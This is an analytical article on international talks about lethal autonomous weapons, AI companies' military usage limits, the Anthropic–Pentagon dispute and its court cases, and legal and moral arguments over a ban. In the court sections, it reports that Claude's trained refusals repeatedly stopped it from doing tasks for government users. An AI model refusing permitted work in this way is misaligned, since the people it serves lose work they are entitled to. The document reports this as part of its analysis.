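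The second prohibition comes closest to the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, but it is narrower. It applies "in the circumstances of their use", so it would rarely rule out a weapon altogether. A commander who could not anticipate what the open-ended munition would hit in a city could not use it there, but might be allowed to use it over an empty stretch of sea. The ICRC's ban would also require people to be able to explain a weapon's effects. A munition that performed well in tests for reasons its engineers did not understand might meet the draft's standard but fail the ICRC's.

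The July draft kept all four prohibitions. On 3 September, with a day and a half of talks left, the chair deleted the one on making and transferring weapons. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, records his explanation that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. He suggested the subject could return in later negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, but neither blocked the text.

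This was an important loss because the other three prohibitions apply only when someone uses a weapon. A government could spend years developing a munition it had no lawful way to use, and it would break none of those three rules until it launched one.

### The measures of human control

One of the December draft's five measures of human control is for states to limit "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". The draft gives no figures for these limits, so a commander could allow a munition to search for ten minutes or ten days.

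Another measure would confine the weapons to a defined perimeter and "restrict their use to military objects". The ICRC later cited this clause as one that restricted autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", but the December draft does not use those words. "Military objects" could mean the same thing. It could also mean any object that the law allows soldiers to attack, including the bus while it carries troops, and a lawyer for an army that wanted to attack buses would surely choose this broader reading.

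The July draft omitted the restriction entirely. The ICRC asked states to replace it with the clearer requirement "that the use of LAWS is restricted to military objectives by nature". The July draft was stricter in another respect, because it required the way a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. None of those four requirements appears by name in the December draft.

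Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the adopted version also dropped all four, along with references to ethical considerations and to the design and development of weapons. That version narrowed the law it invokes from all international law to IHL alone. The organisation attributes the changes to pressure from states including Russia and the United States.

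Changing the body of law affects what the text could say about policing. IHL applies only in armed conflict, while human rights law also applies to the police in peacetime and sets much tighter limits on killing. The chair later described the standard as compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", which might include some human rights law but would not cover ordinary police work.

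| Issue | December 2025 | July 2026 | Adopted 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of control | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Human judgement and control | Control and human judgment |
| Use only against military objects | Yes, as something states "should" ensure | Removed | Not restored |
| Ban on targeting people | No | No | No |
| Ban on making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Yes, with exceptions | Yes | Removed |
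| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Not by name | Required | Removed |
| References to design and development | Yes | Yes | Removed |

The adopted report still has a definition that all 128 parties accepted, and it still ties human control to compliance with the law. Switzerland had set conditions for supporting the text, including that it keep the "essential logic" of two tiers, with clear prohibitions on some systems and effective rules for others. On a first reading of the 3 September draft, the Swiss delegate thought it kept that logic, but warned against further deletions. A week after the report's adoption, Austria complained that a few delegations had made "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

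### Which prohibitions would add to existing law

Most of the prohibitions repeat existing law. IHL already forbids attacks on civilians, weapons that cause unnecessary suffering and weapons that are inherently indiscriminate. Additional Protocol I also prohibits attacks with weapons whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. The December draft adds that users must be able to anticipate those effects. This is useful because a commander who claims to have limited a weapon's effects would also have to show some grounds for expecting those effects, though a good military lawyer would probably ask for such grounds already.

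The ICRC itself describes the clause as a way to put the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. Turkey went further, stating for the record before the report's adoption that the parts of the text phrased as duties only reflect obligations states already have. If other governments share this view, those parts would create no new duties for pilots, commanders or arms companies.

The deleted ban on making and transferring weapons would have added more, because IHL requires states to review a new weapon but does not generally forbid them to manufacture one they may not use. The restriction to military objects would also have added something, at least on the ICRC's reading, because a bus full of troops is now a lawful target. But the restriction was only a recommended measure, so it would have needed stronger wording to bind anyone.

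The ban on targeting people would change the law most. Enemy fighters are lawful targets unless they have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, so existing law does not forbid soldiers to attack them with an autonomous weapon that can recognise these exceptions. The ICRC accepts that its proposal goes beyond existing international humanitarian law, and wants a treaty that would "not merely restate" that law.

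*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters limits when and where armies may use autonomous weapons but "cannot underpin any blanket prohibitions" on existing or near-future ones. This argument works well against the claim that such a ban already exists, but less well against the ICRC's position, because the ICRC is asking states to create one.

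### The case for and against banning weapons that target people

The ICRC's doubts about using these weapons lawfully in combat concern surrendering, sick and wounded soldiers as well as civilians. A man who drops his rifle and raises his hands becomes a protected person within a second or two. A man lying still may be unconscious or aiming a rifle. The ICRC also mentions the rule against "no quarter", which forbids fighting on the basis that nobody will be left alive. An army could break that rule by sending out weapons that cannot recognise a surrender.

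The best reply is that shells and bombs cannot accept a surrender either. A gunner may fire at an occupied trench without checking whether a soldier in it is about to give up. An autonomous drone might do better, because it has no life to protect and can wait for a second look. Engineers could train it to hold fire when it detects raised hands or a white flag. If a ban forced an army to shell the trench instead, more people might die.

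This reply is strong when a weapon strikes soon after people have looked at the target, in a place where everyone is fighting, but weaker for a drone that searches for targets. The gunner's shell lands on a spot that somebody chose because fighters were there, and it does not follow anyone who crawls away. A drone with a profile for human bodies can find the wounded man an hour later, and he still fits the profile. Training could reduce such mistakes, but wounded and surrendering people behave in too many ways for a few visual signals to cover.

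The argument so far concerns what machines can do, and it would be much weaker if tests showed that a weapon recognised surrender and injury more reliably than soldiers do. The ICRC also has a moral objection, which would remain however accurate the weapons became. One of its experts, quoted by JURIST in August, said that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

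If autonomous weapons spread to policing, as the ICRC expects, they would come under human rights law, which allows force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary. A machine that fires at anyone matching a profile could hardly meet that standard. Border guards might still find it attractive because it would be cheaper than keeping people on patrol.

But a rule for war does not necessarily restrain the police. States have banned tear gas as a method of warfare, but their police forces still use it on crowds. The CCW deals with armed conflict, and the adopted text refers only to the law that applies there. A government that wants to keep these weapons away from its police could pass a domestic law without waiting for the talks in Geneva. The ICRC's wording partly meets this objection because it would forbid states to develop the weapons "in all circumstances". If arms companies never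 built them for armies, police forces would have fewer to buy, which makes the loss of the references to development more serious.

The ICRC also fears that armed groups, criminals and terrorists would obtain the weapons. A ban could slow that spread without stopping it. Such people ignore treaties and could build a single crude weapon from a commercial drone and free software, but a group that wanted thousands of reliable ones would find it much easier to steal or buy them from a military that had already paid to develop them.

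The strongest practical objection to a strict ban may be that it would forbid some uses that seem to carry little risk. An army might want guns that automatically fire at intruders to protect a fenced ammunition store in a remote area, where no civilian could wander in by accident. A strict ban would forbid this even if a guard was watching. States could write an exception, but they would then have to define remoteness, fencing and supervision, and other governments would ask for exceptions of their own. The ICRC's proposal contains no exceptions, which would make violations easier for outsiders to recognise. The army in this example would lose little, because human guards could protect the store instead.

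A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be a much greater military disadvantage on a front line where jamming is constant and soldiers on foot do much of the fighting. Ukraine's Saker Scout drone can reportedly find and strike infantry as well as vehicles. If it does so without a person selecting the target, the ban would forbid its attacks on infantry but allow those on tanks. A government fighting for survival would be reluctant to accept such a ban, especially if its enemy had not.

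The rolling text has never included a specific prohibition on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, and the ICRC has continued to press for one. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on its law and policy blog on 3 December 2026, calls for states to revisit this prohibition.

### The votes and the November conference

Support for negotiations grew quickly while the text was getting weaker. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, said the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them parties to the CCW, and still considered the weakened report good enough to start from.

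On 29 October 2026 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on a resolution that urged the parties to the CCW to start negotiating an instrument on these weapons. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 countries voted in favour and nine abstained. The five that voted against were the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea.

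The vote was lopsided, but it created no binding rule. The resolution also asked for "an instrument", which could be a set of voluntary guidelines, so a government could support it without promising to accept a treaty. This helps explain why other counts are lower. In August, Stop Killer Robots had listed 130 countries that supported a legally binding instrument in general. Halfway through the November conference, it counted 98 that supported negotiating one or were open to doing so.

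The parties to the CCW met in Geneva from 16 November for the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, an event held about every five years. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on autonomous weapons, had proposed a fairly ambitious schedule of 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and another 15 in 2028, leading to a draft protocol. A group of seven countries wanted to move faster, with 25 days of talks and a draft in 2027.

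They did not get it. The conference was due to end on 20 November but ran into Saturday the 21st. According to JURIST, it instead gave the Group of Governmental Experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide only after the drafting whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, and the group is to make a recommendation.

The United States wanted voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing IHL governs these weapons and raised procedural objections. According to a United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, the Russian delegate said they had seen no convincing case for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does to civilians. China was less openly opposed. At the same meeting, it welcomed the group's report and asked for a mandate that every party could accept, without saying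 whether the result should be binding.

Around 100 countries support binding rules, and Israel, the United States and Russia are among the opponents, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report that The News International carried. A diplomat quoted in the report, whose country wanted new laws, called the outcome "disappointing" but thought it could have been much worse.

The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided over the conference, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward". They have a point, because the group's previous mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument and the new one is to draft the instrument itself. The ICRC regretted that states had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. Stop Killer Robots had said beforehand that states should reject any mandate that left the outcome unspecified,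 because such a mandate would waste resources. It criticised the result as diluted, which is fair in one respect, because opponents can take part for two years and still refuse a treaty at the end.

The campaign has pointed to a way around the consensus rule. Under Article 8 of the CCW, one or more states can propose a new protocol in writing to the UN Secretary-General, who asks all the parties for their views. If a majority agree, which now means at least 65, the UN must convene a negotiating conference that any state may attend. The 70 parties that backed negotiations in September would be enough if they all replied in favour. But some of them may have supported talks only because consensus would keep the major military powers involved. A protocol written without the United States and Russia would not bind either country unless it joined.

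## Limits set by the companies that supply the AI

A company that sells AI to the military can forbid some uses in its contract, whether or not governments agree on a treaty. Customers accept a supplier's terms of use when they buy access to a language model, so these terms became another way to set red lines once armed forces began buying models built for the general public. A company can set or drop such a limit without anyone else's consent.

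In 2018, after employees protested against its work on Maven, Google pledged not to design AI for weapons or other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. It removed this pledge in February 2025. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when it dropped those words but kept a ban on using its products to develop weapons. Anthropic, which makes Claude, kept two bans in its terms for the Pentagon, and these led to a public break between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026.

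### What Anthropic refused

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public chronology of Anthropic's dealings with the U.S. government. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its ordinary terms. For example, they allowed offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

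Anthropic's chief executive explained the two bans on 26 February 2026 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He defined fully autonomous weapons as ones that choose and attack targets with people "out of the loop entirely". He wrote that today's most advanced AI is "simply not reliable enough" to power them, and that they need safeguards that do not yet exist. He called partially autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, vital to defending democracy, and accepted that fully autonomous ones might also prove critical one day.

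The contract therefore fixed the weapons ban, but Anthropic's reasoning allowed the ban to lapse if the company came to trust the technology. The ICRC, by contrast, objects to weapons that target people on moral grounds. Amodei's case against mass surveillance rested more on principle. He called such surveillance "incompatible with democratic values" and argued that the law had not caught up with what AI can do.

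The ban also did not cover most of the targeting cycle. Claude could summarise intelligence for Maven, as it reportedly did during the war on Iran, because people still approved the targets. The court found that Anthropic could not see what military users asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the two bans.

### The demand for any lawful use

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

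Under that wording, only the law limits a model's use, and US law and policy forbid no category of autonomous weapon. The Pentagon had said publicly that it did not intend to remove people from targeting decisions, but Fortune (2026) noted that the dispute could depend on how each side defined "autonomous". An Anthropic spokesperson told the magazine that the Pentagon's compromise wording came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". The Pentagon wanted permission for something it said it did not plan to do, which suggests that both sides cared mainly about who would decide in future.

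Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. He described this as an "approval role" in operational decisions. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on those decisions beyond its usage policies.

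If Michael's account is right, the offer of exceptions probably made the dispute worse. A military can plan around a flat ban by using another model for the forbidden task, but this is harder when the company might lift the ban during a battle. A commander would also have good reason to object to phoning a supplier for permission.

### The measures against the company

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", which allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier from its systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly two days later. He called the threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. The two remedies do conflict, but the same worry could lie behind both, since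 a military that depends heavily on a product has more reason to fear losing it.

On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He wrote that the company had tried to "STRONG-ARM" the military. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

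The formal designation followed on 3 March. In a four-page memorandum, Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. He also cited the company's contract terms, its alleged demand for an approval role and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He added that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude during a military operation. He was referring to one executive's remark to a software vendor, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use. Talks still continued, and on 4 March Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here".

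### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. The law before her concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and she found that Anthropic did not meet this definition. By then the government had backed away from its claim that the company could access a deployed model, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI, but it still argued that Anthropic might supply a tampered update. Lin concluded that the measures were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, though she stressed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

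The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on the second law. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, two of three judges upheld the exclusion. This law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. He added that the dispute over the military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

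The judges also interpreted some facts differently. Lin gave little weight to refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because that agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

Katsas and Lin also disagreed about motive. Katsas, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused a contract term. Lin pointed out that the two bans had been in force for two years without troubling the Pentagon. The timing cannot settle this, because Anthropic refused the term and made its public statement on the same day. Hegseth demanded a contract term in his ultimatum, not silence, which supports Katsas, but Michael's memorandum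 supports Lin by listing the company's behaviour in the press among the reasons for the designation.

The appeals ruling matters to other suppliers because of how it defines a risk. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority held that the law does not require hostile intent and concerns "what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, shares this concern. The law still requires the Pentagon to determine in writing that an exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

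Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse judged a rehearing likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Unless the full court intervenes, the exclusion under the second law stands, despite Lin's ruling against the first designation and the wider ban.

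### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic, and published part of the contract. The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. It bars them from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

How much this clause restricts depends on its condition. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, so an autonomous weapon that passed its reviews might not breach the clause at all. OpenAI said the contract refers to the policies in force when it was signed, so a looser directive later would not weaken the clause, but the directive already in force is permissive.

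OpenAI also relied on technical limits. It would run its models only in the cloud, behind its own safety systems, and argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This would keep its models out of a drone that has lost its radio link. It would do less to keep them out of server software that directs many simple drones, the arrangement CSIS wants the directive to cover. Amodei, a competitor who had just lost the Pentagon's business, called the reported safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. But a working filter could still block some requests that the contract allows.

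Google's 2018 pledge was a fixed prohibition, although it might not have covered a general-purpose model, because injuring people is not such a model's main purpose. In the principles that replaced the pledge in February 2025, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but does not name any weapon it will refuse to help build. Google's executives argued at the time that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security.

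| Supplier and terms | Limit on weapons | Fixed or deferring? |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 to February 2025 | No AI for technology mainly meant to injure people | Fixed, until Google removed it |
| Google, since February 2025 | Human oversight and respect for international law | Defers to law |
| Anthropic, terms for the Pentagon | No lethal autonomous warfare | Fixed, but the company could revise it |
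| OpenAI, February 2026 contract | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where human control is required | Defers to law and Pentagon policy |
| Any supplier, under Hegseth's January 2026 order | Any lawful use | Defers to law |

The last row covers new Pentagon contracts with Google and every other AI company, whatever their published principles. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. A company limit that defers to Pentagon policy bounds autonomy only as much as that policy does. For autonomous weapons, these companies have therefore mostly left the decision to the reviewers and commanders who were already responsible for it.

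### What NSPM-11 requires of suppliers

Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026 ordered the revision of Directive 3000.09. It also required the military and the intelligence agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that military forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

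A remote off switch that a company could use without permission would clearly break this rule. Contract terms are harder to judge. A ban on autonomous weapons gives a supplier grounds to complain or sue but does not physically prevent anyone from using the model. The memorandum also never mentions "any lawful use", so a company could argue that such a ban is still allowed, but the ban would conflict with Hegseth's January order.

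Refusals trained into a model fall somewhere between the two. If Claude declined to pick a target, an official could say that Anthropic had prevented the model's use. Anthropic could reply that the government tested the model before deploying it and knew how it behaved. A supplier's cloud service raises a similar problem, because whoever runs the computers can usually switch them off. OpenAI's plan to keep its models in the cloud, with its own safety systems, would therefore need terms that satisfy the rule.

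As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. This applies to subcontractors too. A single refusal would probably not be enough, but the memorandum doesn't set a number. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires them, so the government can keep a supplier it needs while it looks for another. They must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days.

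The memorandum also cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its accompanying guidance, which included a list of prohibited uses. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. So within a few months the administration withdrew some of the state's own fixed limits and made it harder for suppliers to keep theirs.

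### Company or state

The first argument for letting the state, rather than suppliers, set the limits is accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut off funding, but neither can vote out a company's chief executive. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche of the Justice Department as saying that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". If every supplier wrote its own rules of war, a commander whose system combined five companies' software could face five sets of rules. Any of those companies might also adopt worse rules than the government's.

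Relying on a supplier that may object also raises a practical worry. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the think tank America First Policy Institute, backed the government in the appeals case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". This is persuasive for a system already in use, where a sudden refusal could get people killed. It is less persuasive against a limit that both sides knew about when they signed, because the military can buy something else for the forbidden task.

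Amodei wrote that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, that choosing contractors is its prerogative, and that Anthropic would help it move to another supplier. On this account, Anthropic was only declining to sell its product for a job it judged the product unfit to do. Manufacturers do this routinely, and the people who built and tested a model may know more than a buyer about how it fails.

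Deciding whether a model is "reliable enough" requires both a measurement and a judgement. Suppose tests show that a model attacks a civilian vehicle by mistake once in every 500 strikes. The maker may be best placed to measure that rate, but whether it is acceptable depends on what soldiers would otherwise use, how urgent the mission is and how much harm each mistake would do. Officials are accountable for that judgement. The maker may also know little about the rest of the weapon, which could include sensors and safeguards that catch some of the model's errors.

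But the government has not said what error rate it would accept either, and leaves that decision to its reviewers. A supplier asked to allow any lawful use would have to trust reviews whose results it may never see. If the reviewers do their job well, they should reject an unreliable weapon themselves, and the supplier's ban would restrict the military little. The ban could still prevent a serious mistake if they approved such a weapon, provided the Pentagon obeyed it.

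If a company refuses a sale, the Pentagon can still turn to another company, train its own model or adapt one with freely available weights, so the refusal does not decide policy for everyone. The June memorandum also encourages agencies to use diverse suppliers. A company's red line therefore has the most effect when nobody else can match its product. The democratic objection is also strongest in that case, because a few executives would be limiting what an elected government can do.

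The state has the better claim to set the rules, but that does not settle how it may treat a company that refuses them. Even Lin, who ruled against the government, accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude. The harder question in court was whether it could also label the company a security risk and cut it off from other customers. Penalties that severe would discourage suppliers from reporting that a product is unsafe, which a military should want to know. But if a government could never exclude a supplier over its contract terms, it would have to accept whatever limits its most important suppliers chose.

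Congress could reduce the conflict by writing limits on autonomous weapons into law. "Any lawful use" would then exclude whatever the law forbade, for every supplier, and companies would have less reason to set their own limits.

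## The legal and moral arguments over a prohibition

Whether a legislature or a treaty should set such limits depends on what is wrong with relying on existing rules for autonomous weapons. Opponents of a prohibition argue that the law of war already covers these weapons and that accurate machines could save lives. Supporters argue that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what the weapons do, and that letting a machine select people to kill wrongs those people. These arguments support different rules, and only one of them, in one version, would justify banning all autonomous targeting.

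### Whether existing law is enough

*Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that Russia and the United States oppose a new treaty because they consider existing law sufficient. The United States made the argument in full in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General. It argued that IHL applies to every autonomous weapon and already forbids indiscriminate ones, and that IHL's duties fall on people, so a machine never has to make a legal judgment. On this view, a new ban would therefore either repeat the law or forbid weapons that people could use lawfully.

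Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, defend the claim about indiscriminate weapons by separating unlawful weapons from unlawful uses. Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1990–91 Gulf War were too inaccurate to hit a military target in a city, but Iraq could have fired them lawfully at troops in open desert. Similarly, a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians could lawfully attack tanks in a remote desert if its users could keep it there. A weapon designed to attack people in cities would be unlawful in itself if it had the same defect.

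Schmitt and Thurnher think the law would very rarely forbid an autonomous weapon outright. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) interprets the ban on inherently indiscriminate weapons much more broadly than they do. It compares using a weapon whose output people cannot understand, predict or explain to firing blind, and concludes that weapons that keep learning after launch are probably indiscriminate by nature. A drone that keeps learning but is meant only for empty desert could therefore be lawful on Schmitt and Thurnher's reading and forbidden on the ICRC's. Because lawyers disagree this much about the existing rule, a clearer one would not be redundant.

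Both sides agree that the law binds people and not machines. They disagree over whether people can make the necessary judgments before launch. Schmitt and Thurnher say that people still make the decisions, but earlier. Someone programs how much doubt should stop an attack, for instance by making the weapon hold back when a target is the size of a child, and the commander decides whether those settings suit the place. The commander must also choose another weapon if it would be as effective, with less harm to civilians and no significant extra risk to its operator.

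The ICRC objects that users probably won't know what will trigger a strike, or when and where. Users must therefore judge in advance every strike the weapon could make, which is possible only under strict limits on its targets and surroundings. Schmitt and Thurnher accept part of this. IHL sets no limit on how long a weapon may operate after its last programming, but they write that the decision to use it generally becomes less reasonable as that time grows, because civilians may have changed their routines.

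Some legal judgments also depend on facts that sensors cannot detect. In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base remains protected if the motive is personal gain, but becomes a lawful target during the theft if the aim is to help the enemy. Governments also disagree about what some signals mean. According to the ICRC, France and Belgium treat a white flag as a surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk, so an engineer programming one weapon for all four armies would have to choose between the two meanings.

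Lawyers also disagree about what counts as one attack. Suppose a drone hits ten radars in one flight, and one of them is broken and stands beside an occupied house. If the whole flight is one attack, the commander can weigh the total civilian harm against the value of all ten radars. If each strike is a separate attack, as the ICRC argues, the commander would have to justify hitting the broken radar by itself and probably could not.

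These differences have come up in Geneva. The United States told delegates in 2025 that IHL does not require "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will, whereas the ICRC holds that the law requires human judgment specific to each context. Turkey told the Geneva expert group in September 2026 that the group's text creates no new duties, according to a United Nations transcript. It added that it has not joined Additional Protocol I and does not accept that the clauses containing "must" reflect settled customary law. Existing duties therefore differ between states.

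The United States wants to clarify the law first and then look for gaps. With six other countries, it has proposed draft articles that would, among other things, forbid designing autonomous weapons to target civilians. It therefore accepts that spelling out the law for these weapons is useful, but it objects to a binding treaty. Human Rights Watch (2021) wants a treaty to "clarify and strengthen" the law. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), delegates at the November 2026 conference considered wording under which a new instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". By the early hours of the last day, the words "prohibitions and restrictions" had disappeared from the proposal.

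If a treaty only restated the law, governments that obey the law would lose little by signing it. Their resistance suggests they expect it to restrict something. They could reply that careless wording might accidentally prohibit useful weapons, which is a fair worry, but one about drafting. Schmitt and Thurnher also called a ban premature in 2013 because no fully autonomous weapons had gone beyond the design stage. That reason no longer holds because Russia has used drones that can find and attack targets without an operator.

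Existing law already applies to autonomous weapons, which gives states a reason to review each weapon properly and publish how they interpret the rules. A ban on using these weapons to target people would still add to that law, because it would forbid some attacks that are now lawful.

### The accountability gap

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned or misunderstood its orders. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow argues that using such a weapon would be wrong for these reasons:

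- War can be just only if someone can fairly take the blame for wrongful deaths. An army that ignores this treats its enemies "like vermin".
- The programmers are not to blame if they disclosed the risk, or if the machine has learned to make choices that they could neither predict nor control.
- The commander is not to blame, because the machine chose the target.
- The machine is not to blame, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.

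One objection to requiring that someone be to blame for deaths in war is that soldiers and civilians die in accidents that are nobody's fault. Sparrow accepts this. He objects to weapons that make it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible, so his argument depends on how often this would happen.

Most critics attack the claim about the commander. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that people program the weapon and decide when to launch it. Anyone who programs it to commit a war crime is responsible for that crime, and so is a commander who knew or should have known about the programming and did nothing. But in Sparrow's example nobody programmed the crime. The critics can still reply that launching the weapon was reckless if the commander knew it might act on reasons of its own, and that if the weapon was predictable, the commander is responsible for what it did.

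Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to hold officers entirely responsible for a weapon's choices if they could not control them. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can make decisions but are not morally responsible for them, and whom commanders do not fully control. The comparison partly helps his critics, because people do blame commanders for sending children into battle, even when they cannot blame them for every shot a child fires. They could likewise blame an officer for launching an uncontrollable weapon, and a law against using one would make that blame official.

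Criminal cases raise a narrower problem because prosecutors usually have to prove what the accused intended or knew. ESIL's *Filling the Empty Box* warns that this may be impossible in some cases, so an act could be an international crime without anyone being criminally liable. In the December 2025 Geneva draft, the GGE on LAWS wrote that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". This prevents a commander from blaming the software, but it doesn't help a prosecutor prove what the commander knew.

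The hardest case is one in which everyone takes reasonable care. Suppose the search-box munition from the earlier example has passed honestly conducted tests, and its makers have disclosed that it sometimes confuses civilian radars with military ones. The commander chooses ten square kilometres of empty farmland, checks fresh images and limits the flight to 30 minutes. Ten minutes after launch, two weather researchers drive into the area and switch on a mobile radar that resembles a listed military model. The munition destroys the radar and kills them both.

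Probably nobody has committed a war crime. The United States says that a state is responsible for every wrongful act of its armed forces, but if nobody broke the law, there may be no wrongful act, and the researchers' families may be owed nothing. The result would be much the same if a gun crew had fired at a real radar and the researchers had driven up beside it while the shell was in the air. Sparrow himself accepts that an officer who uses a merely unpredictable weapon is in a similar position to one who fires long-range artillery. This case therefore doesn't show a gap in responsibility unique to autonomous weapons.

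The munition does leave more time for such an accident, because its flight gives the researchers 30 times as long to arrive as a shell that is in the air for one minute. If each careful mission has a one in 1,000 chance of killing civilians this way, an army that flies 5,000 missions should expect it to happen about five times. The officials who approve the programme can foresee that total, even though no commander can foresee which mission will go wrong. Those officials should answer for accepting it, though a criminal trial is a poor way to hold them accountable.

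No-fault compensation would help the families more than a search for someone to prosecute. Automatic records would also help them more than that search, provided someone outside the chain of command could see them. The United States says such records could make autonomous weapons easier to investigate than ordinary ones.

The accountability argument is strongest against machines whose choices nobody can foresee, and it supports banning them. Sparrow says fire-and-forget weapons raise no new ethical questions, so his argument gives little reason to ban a predictable radar-hunting munition. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects even the case for banning unpredictable machines, arguing that autonomous weapons "are not morally problematic in principle".

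### Dignity

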